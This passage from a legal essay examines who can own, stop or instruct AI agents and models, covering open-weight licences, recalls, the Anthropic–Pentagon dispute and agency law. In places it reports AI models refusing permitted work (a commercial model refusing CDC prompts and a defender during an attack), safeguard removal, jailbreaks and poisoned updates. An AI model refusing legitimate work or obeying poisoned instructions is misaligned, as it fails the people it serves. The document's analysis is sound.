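Under the rule for public clouds, nobody gets title until they have taken control. Title therefore can't give the new owner control, although the prospect of getting title might motivate them to take it. Fagan makes nearly the same point against automatic government ownership. A government that declared itself the owner of every stray agent would still have to capture each one, and would have less reason to hurry if it had no competitors.

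His proposal is most convincing for a useful agent, such as a tax-filing service that has lost its owner. Its captor would want title to sell the service, or to invest in it without worrying that a rival might take it. The government would also know whom to tax.

PlugX is a much less attractive prize. Sekoia needed only $7 and some skill to take over the command address, so the obstacle was its lack of permission to change other people's computers, not the lack of a reward. Owning the malware wouldn't have given it that permission. Ownership might also have made Sekoia responsible for a worm that was still spreading, which is a good reason not to claim it. A bounty could compensate a captor for that risk, but in most countries Sekoia would still have needed the authorities to allow the clean-up.

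Fagan also writes that "One either has control of the code or not", which is too simple for software that copies itself. Sekoia could command any infected computer that contacted its server, but it could not control the copies on disconnected networks or unplugged USB drives. This family of the worm had four known command addresses, and in 2024 Aimé and Meslay were still unsure what had happened to the other three. If Sekoia had claimed title under Fagan's rule, it is unclear which copies it would have owned.

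Fagan acknowledges in a footnote that cloud contracts and federal hacking law forbid people from breaking into accounts to capture an agent, but says that these could change to permit the capture of untraceable AI. Such a change would need a careful test of what counts as untraceable. When Shambaugh first wrote about the agent that attacked him, nobody had claimed it, but its operator was still running it. A stranger who had broken in during those days might have claimed to be its new owner. The law could impose a waiting period, as it does for a mislaid wallet, but a harmful agent would keep running in the meantime.

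The courts in the botnet cases avoided this difficulty by authorizing people to stop the malware without giving anyone title to it. The FBI deleted PlugX from thousands of computers without claiming to own any copy. Fagan's bounty for malicious agents could work the same way, since he would pay either the first person to eliminate the agent or someone who took custody of it. He also notes that the owner of a private server can cut its power even if the agent on it is encrypted. If the distributor's forgotten agent is still buying pans from that unused cloud account, the cloud company can suspend the account before anyone settles who owns the agent.

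## Open-weight models after release

Suspending a cloud account is enough to stop an agent that runs in one place. But some developers put their models online for anyone to download, and the copies then run on machines the developer doesn't know about. The developer can't easily stop those copies, and it isn't clear that it owns them either, so the first and third premises are both in doubt.

### What changes at the download

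In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. The files are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with instructions for running them with several common programs. A user downloads the files, loads the weights into the memory of enough processors, and starts one of these programs. None of this requires Moonshot's help, so existing copies would keep working even if the company went bankrupt.

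A user would need twenty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold K3's weights. Smaller models are much easier to run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Willison (2026) welcomed in September as a model to run locally, has 30 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

The developer loses all four of the abilities that make up operational control over each copy that someone downloads.

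| Ability | If the developer hosts the model | If a user runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | The developer can record requests and replies | The developer learns at most that someone downloaded the files |
| Halting | The developer can refuse requests or shut down running copies | Only the user, or whoever runs the user's machines, can shut the copy down |
| Redirecting | The developer can change the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, which the user may ignore |
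| Excluding others | The developer can close accounts | Anyone with the files can pass them on |

Suppose the kitchen-equipment distributor moved its purchasing agent to a copy of K3 on a server in its own basement. The night supervisor could then stop the model by unplugging the server, without calling a vendor. The distributor would have operational control of a model it didn't own, and Moonshot could not control that copy even though it held whatever title existed.

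### What the developer still owns

Copyright would be the developer's most useful right because, unlike a contract, it would let the developer object to copying by people who never agreed to the licence. Whether copyright covers model weights is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) reports no settled precedent and describes protection as unlikely, because copyright requires a human author.

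The argument for protection is that people shape the weights by choosing the training data, the algorithm and the settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices are enough to make them authors. Similarly, a photographer chooses the scene and the settings, and the camera records the image. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will contain, while nobody training a model chooses the value of any particular weight.

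*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that the human contribution is at least as abstract in adjusting a model's weights as in typing a prompt. It adds that weights are functional, which counts against copyright protection because American copyright law protects expression and not methods of operation. Developers could answer that the law protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that nobody typed. *The Mirage* disputes this comparison because a compiled program mostly derives from code that a person wrote.

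Even a clear copyright would not fully satisfy the first premise, because Moonshot wouldn't own the files on the distributor's disk, just as a novelist doesn't own a reader's copy of the novel. Running a model copies the weights into memory, so a copyright owner might have grounds to object to an unlicensed user running it. But the owner would still have to find that user and bring a claim against them.

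Other people may have rights in the same files. Models can memorise parts of their training data, possibly including a novel. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if the weights contain a copy of the novel, downloading them to a company's server makes another copy and directly infringes the novelist's copyright. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in the weights a fixed copy, though *Probabilistic "Copies"* notes that the Office cited no cases for this. A novelist might therefore have a stronger claim over the distributor's copy than the company that trained the model does.

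Before release, a developer can also protect its weights as a trade secret. Publishing the weights ends that protection because it depends on secrecy, although unpublished training data can remain a trade secret. Trademark law protects the model's name, so Moonshot might use it against someone who sold an altered model as the official Kimi K3, but that person could keep running the model under another name.

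### What the licences ask

The K3 licence is short and generous. Moonshot AI lets anyone who obtains a copy use, modify, sell and redistribute it free of charge, on these conditions:

- Users must keep the copyright notice and obey the law.
- A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months.
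- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

The second and third conditions do not apply to users who keep the model and its outputs inside their own organisation, or to customers of Moonshot and its certified partners. The licence requires legal compliance but does not list forbidden uses, and it has no termination clause. If the distributor's K3 agent bought ten thousand pans by mistake, the distributor would not have broken any of these conditions, and Moonshot would have no ground in the licence for telling it to stop.

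Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) reserves much more power for Meta. It forbids military uses, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure and attempts to remove safety measures, among many other things. It also withholds the licence for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union, although the model files work just as well there as elsewhere. These people and companies may still use other firms' products that contain such a model.

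Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, the company may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The clause gives Meta a right to have the model stopped, but leaves the stopping to the person who broke the rules. If that person refused, Meta would have to do the following:

1. Find out about the forbidden use.
2. Identify the user and show that the model is Llama, which may be harder if the user has altered it.
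3. Show that the user is bound by the licence or has infringed a copyright.
4. Persuade a court with power over the user to order deletion.
5. Check that the user has deleted every copy.

Under Meta's licence agreement, a licence begins when someone accepts the agreement or gains access to the model, so Meta would presumably say that anyone with a copy has agreed to the terms. A person who got the files from a friend and never saw the agreement could dispute that. If that argument succeeds and copyright does not protect the weights, Meta might have no claim against that person.

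Many developers don't reserve a right to object to particular uses. Of the 500 leading models that *Current Model Cards* examined, 61.4 percent had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which can't restrict the fields in which people use the software. Meta has moved in the same direction by releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. It may have lost little by this, since its earlier attempts at enforcement had gone poorly.

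### LLaMA and its descendants

In early 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days the full model was online. Anyone who downloaded it from a stranger had made no agreement with Meta, so the company had to rely on copyright. On 20 March it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice about a repository that it said was hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that most or all of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original (Meta, 2023).

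Meta got this result without a court ruling on whether weights can be copyrighted, because websites generally act on such notices before any dispute is settled. But the notice did not affect copies that people had already saved. In June, two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that Meta had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

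Meta later released Llama models publicly under licences, but this didn't give it much more control. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reports that leading Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool with potential military applications. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibits military uses but that "enforcement remains a challenge".

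Reuters relied on academic papers and analysts, and the papers are evidence that researchers developed a tool, but not that soldiers used it. Meta could skip the first two steps of enforcement because the researchers had described their work in print. A user who wanted to hide a military project could choose not to publish. The fourth step looks close to hopeless, because a Chinese court would have to order institutions linked to China's army to delete software at an American company's request, and somebody would then have to inspect their computers.

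Meta had more success in 2026 against a distributor it could contact. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes a notice to the Heretic project, which distributed versions of Llama and other models without their original safeguards. The project removed all its Llama versions from the repositories it controlled. It also set up a mirror in Germany, planned others, and began developing ways to keep its models available without relying on any single service. Techyon's account is weak evidence because it summarizes a Reddit post. It also doesn't suggest that people who had already downloaded the models deleted them. If the account is accurate, Meta got the one party it could identify to comply, but also gave that party a reason to depend less on services that respond to legal notices.

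### What a recall could reach

When a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, it can usually find the owners through registration records, and most owners want working brakes. The European Union's AI Act extends the idea of recall to AI models. Article 93 of the Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Commission guidance confirms that the rules cover free models and providers outside the Union, so Moonshot wouldn't be exempt from a request because it is Chinese or gives K3 away.

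Moonshot could stop distributing K3 through its own page by deleting the page. A recall would also require getting back or disabling the copies people already have. Moonshot has no complete list of who has copies, and it can't disable them remotely. Its licence gives it no express right to demand deletion from a user who has followed the rules. The Commission's request would therefore go to a company that met neither half of the third premise for most of the copies. The problem extends beyond one company or country, but Chinese developers are especially important here. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that their models make up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face.

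A recall could still reduce the use of a large model considerably, because most people need someone else's help to get it or run it.

In early October 2026, the download site Hugging Face took down an altered model whose creator had marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site still had others with similar descriptions, including some by the same creator. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed for malicious hacking, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. The company didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others. Removal also doesn't stop a person with a saved copy from uploading it elsewhere under a new name.

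Cloud hosts matter more for a model the size of K3, since few users have twenty suitable processors. According to Willison, seven companies were offering access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. If all seven agreed to stop, their customers would have to find another host or buy a lot of equipment.

Moonshot's licence may have made hosts easier for governments to reach. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud platform that resells models to need a contract with Moonshot. Earlier open-weight releases required no dealings between host and developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it's unclear whether American courts would let the government ban the use of a freely downloaded model, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information.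 Governments are more used to restricting commercial contracts. If the United States put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host that paid it for a licence would clearly be doing business with it. The Treasury had trouble in the Tornado Cash case partly because the supposed contract had no other party, whereas the host's contract would be with Moonshot.

Regulators can also reach large deployers, because a bank or an airline has an address, lawyers and auditors. Moonshot's display condition helps regulators find some of them, since the biggest consumer products have to show users the name "Kimi K3". But Article 93 covers requests to providers, so a regulator would need another legal power to compel a bank to stop using its own copy.

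Besides these companies, individuals run small models on laptops, criminals run models while trying to avoid detection, and some copies remain on abandoned systems whose operators would never read a recall notice. A recall would probably reach the distributor long before it reached any of these people, so it would be a poor way to prevent deliberate harm.

### Safeguards in the weights

If nobody can recall a model, the developer's last good opportunity to limit what it does is before release. Filters and account checks on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, warns that users can remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards much more easily than a closed model's. It adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so. Even a weak safeguard may therefore restrain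 most people, though not the determined attackers who cause the most concern.

Researchers are trying to make safeguards that last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the methods by the stage at which a developer uses them, from choosing the training data to monitoring after deployment. One training-stage method, tamper-resistant unlearning, is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model so that further training won't easily restore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best versions can withstand several hundred steps of retraining by red teams, researchers who act as attackers. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, and several hundred steps is very little compared with the training that produced the model.

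Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November 2025 update, cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly. A plausible explanation is that a user would have to teach the model something new instead of restoring an ability it once had. However, the update describes the technical methods as immature overall. A year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

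The framework recommends assessing a release by the worst version that somebody could make from it. Auditors would need full access to the weights, and the developer would need to run the tests before release, while it could still decide to withhold the model. This seems right to me only if someone acts on the results, and a developer that has spent heavily on training has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous results in favor of release.

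*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also says developers should build safeguards into the model, but notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around their safety rules. Closed models are therefore an imperfect standard of comparison. But their developers can fix a weakness for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

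A durable safeguard would reduce the harm that some copies could do, but nobody could use it to stop them. It would also be little help to the distributor, because an agent can order too many pans without any dangerous knowledge.

### Control for the user

People who favour open release can fairly reply that the user gains the control the developer loses. A company with its own copy doesn't have to worry that a vendor will suspend its account, withdraw a model it relies on or read its confidential data. Interconnected mentions data confidentiality as a reason some customers prefer to run models on infrastructure they trust.

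In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model while responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, after a commercial frontier model refused to help. A vendor's safeguards can misclassify a defender who is studying an attack as an attacker. Hugging Face needed help immediately, and with an open-weight model it didn't have to persuade a vendor first.

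This is a strong reply on behalf of careful users. It is much weaker for people whom a careless or malicious user might harm, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same freedom. The user also takes over supervision. A vendor might notice an unusual burst of requests, but nobody outside the building would notice what a copy in the distributor's basement was doing. Having a system on one's own computer does not always make it easy to stop, since Summer Yue had OpenClaw on hers and still had to run to stop it.

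Few sellers of kitchen equipment would buy twenty expensive processors to run K3. The distributor would more likely rent them, and the company that owned them could then switch off the distributor's copy.

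## When someone other than the owner can stop the system

If the distributor rented processors, it would be back in the position of most customers. Someone could stop its agent, perhaps within seconds, but that person would work for another company, which puts the third premise in doubt. Who can stop a system depends mostly on where the running copy is.

### Four arrangements

The table shows who has the four abilities that make up operational control. The vendor normally owns the model wherever it runs, while the buyer of a device owns the device.

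| Arrangement | Observe | Halt | Redirect | Exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reached through the vendor's service | The vendor; the customer sees its own requests and replies | The vendor; the customer can stop sending requests | The vendor changes the model; the customer changes its instructions | The vendor, by closing accounts |
| A model in the customer's cloud account | The customer, through its logs; the cloud company, as far as its systems and the contract allow | The customer; the cloud company | The customer, through its instructions; the vendor, through new versions | The customer, through its account settings; the cloud company, which can also shut out the customer |
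| A copy on an isolated network | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor | The customer, through its instructions; the vendor, if the customer installs a new version | The customer |
| A device that depends on the maker's server | The maker sees what reaches the server; the buyer sees what the device does | The maker; the buyer can switch off the device | Mostly the maker | The maker decides which devices to serve; the buyer decides who handles the device |

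If the distributor moved the model from the vendor's service to its own cloud account, it could shut the model down itself, although the cloud company could still suspend the account over an unpaid bill. When a model runs on a customer's isolated network, the customer has nearly all the control over it. American courts spent much of 2026 on a dispute about how much power the owner still has in that situation.

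### Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic owns Claude, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could do little with these copies. Its part in the deployment ended once it had supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, and it could not see the department's prompts. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and they had no effect on the model.

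Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see whether the Pentagon was respecting them.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

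Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified it. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during one. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static and that the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" it. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They feared that Anthropic might poison a new version before delivering it.

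Anthropic had also challenged the designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them or their updates. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

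### Two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising its views on AI. She also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it could not reach deployed models. Updating Claude means training a new model to replace the old one, and both the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement before anyone relies on it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

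The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could hide something harmful in an update. The government therefore needed some reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, and she did not think an open argument about contract terms provided one.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September. Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation in this sense doesn't require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's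 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". It also had some evidence that design choices affect users. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

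Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her main objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

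The courts disagreed mostly about law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute, and neither court's reasoning depended on a hidden off switch. They differed on whether a supplier's influence over the next version is enough to make it a risk without any sign of bad intent.

The exclusion stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

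### Control before delivery and control while running

Anthropic had a good deal of control over Claude Gov before delivery. It chose how to train the model, negotiated the terms of use and decided what to put in the next version. Once a copy was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic had none of the four abilities over it. A lorry manufacturer that fits a speed limiter is in much the same position. The limiter works even on journeys the manufacturer never hears about, but the manufacturer can't apply the brakes.

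Control before delivery deals only with dangers that somebody foresaw. If a copy of Claude Gov malfunctioned in an unexpected way, Anthropic could train a replacement for the Pentagon to test and install, but that would take far too long to count as a stop. Someone at the Pentagon or its contractor would need to switch off the faulty copy in the meantime, and Anthropic might not know that anything was wrong.

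The distinction can be hard for a customer to notice, though. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem once it found out, and nothing in Lin's record suggests that the CDC suspected malice. But a scientist whose prompt is refused gets no answer, whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from someone at the vendor stepping in that day. The majority's worry about design was therefore reasonable even if everything Anthropic said about the kill switch was true. It is less clear that the worry justified excluding the company, since the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic under ordinary procurement rules.

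Updates are an intermediate case because the vendor decides what goes into a new version and the customer decides whether to install it. A customer that refuses every update is safe from unwelcome changes but is left with an ageing model. Testing updates gives the customer some protection while still letting it install new versions. Tests should reveal whether the model openly refuses tasks the customer cares about, but they might miss a concealed instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances. When the court heard the case in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair concern about hidden behaviour, but it applies equally to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

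A contract is also a form of control before delivery, but a weak one in this case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of Anthropic's red lines. Such a term would have given Anthropic a say during an operation, but only if the Pentagon chose to call. In the order, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage restrictions.

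Anthropic couldn't see what its model was doing, and its only other way to learn how the model was used was to ask. One of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software.

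### Two customers who lost access

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the government, runs a platform called USAi that offers AI models to other agencies. That day, it told them it was suspending all Anthropic models immediately. Agencies that relied on USAi lost access to Claude through the platform, although Anthropic owned the model and wanted them to keep using it. The GSA could remove Claude from USAi without owning the model or having access to its weights. Other agencies had even simpler methods, such as the firewall blocks that the Department of Homeland Security planned to use.

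A court may eventually make a host restore a service, but much more slowly than the host can remove it. The agencies argued in court that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this and held that the orders of GSA and several other agencies were unlawful. She had issued her first injunction against the government on 26 March, 27 days after GSA announced the suspension.

The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, even though Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. An organisation that depends on a model can usually turn it off quickly but may need months to replace it.

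Buyers can lose a device's functions even when they have both title and possession. Humane, an American start-up, sold a wearable assistant called the AI Pin, which relied on the company's servers to answer questions. In February 2025, Humane announced that it was selling much of its business to the computer maker HP and would close the servers ten days later. After that, a pin could still report its battery level, but it couldn't answer a question or make a call. The buyers still owned their pins and could turn them off, but they couldn't keep them working.

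Neither customer had a runaway system, and being unable to keep a system running is usually less dangerous than being unable to stop it. But both problems arise because whoever runs the server decides whether the system runs. If the distributor's agent had been ordering insulin for a hospital, an unexpected stop at two in the morning could have done more harm than a few hundred unwanted pans.

### Whether a contract can return control

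Contracts can return some of these abilities to an owner, and they work best when they require the other company to provide a tool. Suppose the distributor's agent is again spending £12,000 an hour on pans, and only the vendor can stop it. If the distributor calls at two in the morning and the vendor's support desk opens at nine, the agent will spend another £84,000 before anyone answers. If the vendor has promised to stop an agent within fifteen minutes of a call, that falls to £3,000 at most. A stop button on the distributor's own screen would save most of that £3,000 and would work even when the support desk was closed.

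The distributor could ask for terms that cover each ability:

- Observing: a live record of what the agent does, with an alert when spending is unusual.
- Halting: a button for each agent, and a deadline for the vendor to act on a call.
- Redirecting: the right to stay on a tested version for a fixed period, and notice before the vendor changes it.
- Excluding others: a list of the vendor's staff who can operate the agent, and notice before the vendor suspends the account.

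The last request will be the hardest to get. A vendor that suspects an agent of fraud will want to suspend it immediately, and the distributor would presumably want that too if a thief had taken over the account. A reasonable compromise would allow immediate suspension for specific dangers and require notice for everything else, such as a disagreement over prices. The vendor could still break the agreement and shut the agent off without notice. The distributor could then sue for its losses, but the agent would remain off in the meantime.

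A contract also can't easily undo choices the vendor made in training. Hegseth had directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause removes the vendor's legal objection to a use, but it doesn't make a model perform a task it was trained to refuse. The Pentagon would also need a promise about how the vendor trains the model, and tests to check that the vendor kept it.

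For a device, the most useful contract term would let buyers connect it to another server if the maker closes its own. The maker would have to prepare for this while it still had money and engineers, for example by depositing the server software with a third party that would release it if the servers closed. A promise to keep the servers running protects buyers much less, because a company that closes them has often run out of money. Somebody would also have to pay to run the replacement server.

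A customer may refuse to let a vendor keep control of a model on the customer's network. Anthropic could have asked for usage reports, outside audits or a remote off switch. But a military customer has good reasons not to give a supplier an off switch, since an enemy who broke into the supplier's systems could use it too. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a vendor's ability to enforce its restrictions might also help the Pentagon exclude that vendor. Anthropic's best argument in California was that it had no off switch, and a vendor that negotiated for one could not make that argument.

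Bargaining power limits what a customer can negotiate. The Pentagon had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and still couldn't get the company to drop two restrictions. A kitchen equipment distributor is unlikely to get a large vendor to rewrite its standard terms. It would do better to choose a vendor that already provides a stop button, and to keep a second one in its own program around the model.

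## Agency law and the right to give instructions

Agency law has detailed rules about people who act for others, such as brokers and employees. Those rules are a fairly good guide to who pays for unwanted pans, but much less help in stopping a purchasing agent from ordering them. A distributor that can't get a stop button from its vendor might still feel entitled to give the agent instructions, because it put the agent to work and the word "agent" suggests someone who has to follow them.

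### What makes someone an agent

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. The agent must be loyal to the principal, stay within the authority the principal has given, and comply with lawful instructions.

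*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes an official comment that this control requires the principal to keep the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. These capacities match observing, redirecting and halting, three of the four abilities that make up operational control. With a human agent, the legal right usually brings the practical ability. A purchasing manager who reads an email saying "stop buying pans" understands it and knows that ignoring it could mean losing the job and facing a lawsuit.

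A program isn't an agent in law. Under the Restatement, only a person can ordinarily be one, and a company counts as a person. The textbook author Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent to the relationship and that the threat of liability doesn't deter it. On the traditional view, the program is a tool, and whoever uses it acts through it. The distributor therefore has no right to the program's obedience, but it can have a right to instruct people, such as its own staff or a contractor who has agreed to take instructions.

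The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 uses the phrase "electronic agent" in a different sense from agency law. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time. The purchasing agent easily fits this definition. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

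In the November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that "it is unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an AI agent's actions could bind the user or the company deploying it, as quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

### Authority and access

Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority, and both differ from what a password provides.

| | What it depends on | When it ends |
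|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | What the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done | Usually when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice |
| Apparent authority | What an outsider reasonably believes about the agent's authority, because of something the principal has said or done | When that belief stops being reasonable |
| Technical access | Whether a system accepts the credential | When somebody disables the credential, or it expires |

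Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the agent believes, and apparent authority on what the third party believes. A buyer whose manager has privately set a limit of two pallets has no actual authority to order a third, but may have apparent authority if the supplier has filled larger orders before and doesn't know about the limit. The supplier's website checks the buyer's password, and that check doesn't depend on what the buyer or the supplier believes.

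A user's permission may not entitle an AI agent to use a website if the company that runs the site objects. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts. The district court rejected, at least for now, the argument that the agent necessarily inherits the customer's authorisation to access the site. It issued an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal.

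### An order at 12:05

Suppose the distributor's managing director decides at noon that the agent has bought enough, types "you may no longer place orders" into its chat window and tells the purchasing department. Nobody disables the login to the supplier's website. At 12:05 the agent orders another £1,000 pallet. The supplier's system confirms the order, and a van leaves at 12:30.

If the agent were a human buyer who had read the message, the buyer's actual authority would have ended at noon. Apparent authority would have continued, because the supplier had been filling this buyer's orders for months and had not been told of the change. The distributor would have to pay for the pans, but could claim the loss from the buyer who disobeyed.

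The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same rule in *Roberts v. Pacific Spine Specialists, LLC* (2017). Warren Roberts, a surgeon, had authorised his lawyer to offer to drop a lawsuit with neither side paying the other. Three days later, he emailed the lawyer asking him not to dismiss the case until they had talked. The other side accepted the offer without knowing about the email, so the court held Roberts to the settlement. It didn't need to decide whether the email had revoked the lawyer's authority. The decision is unpublished, so it has little weight as precedent. Roberts's lawyer also made the offer while he still had authority, whereas the 12:05 order went out after the revocation. But the supplier also didn't know about the revocation.

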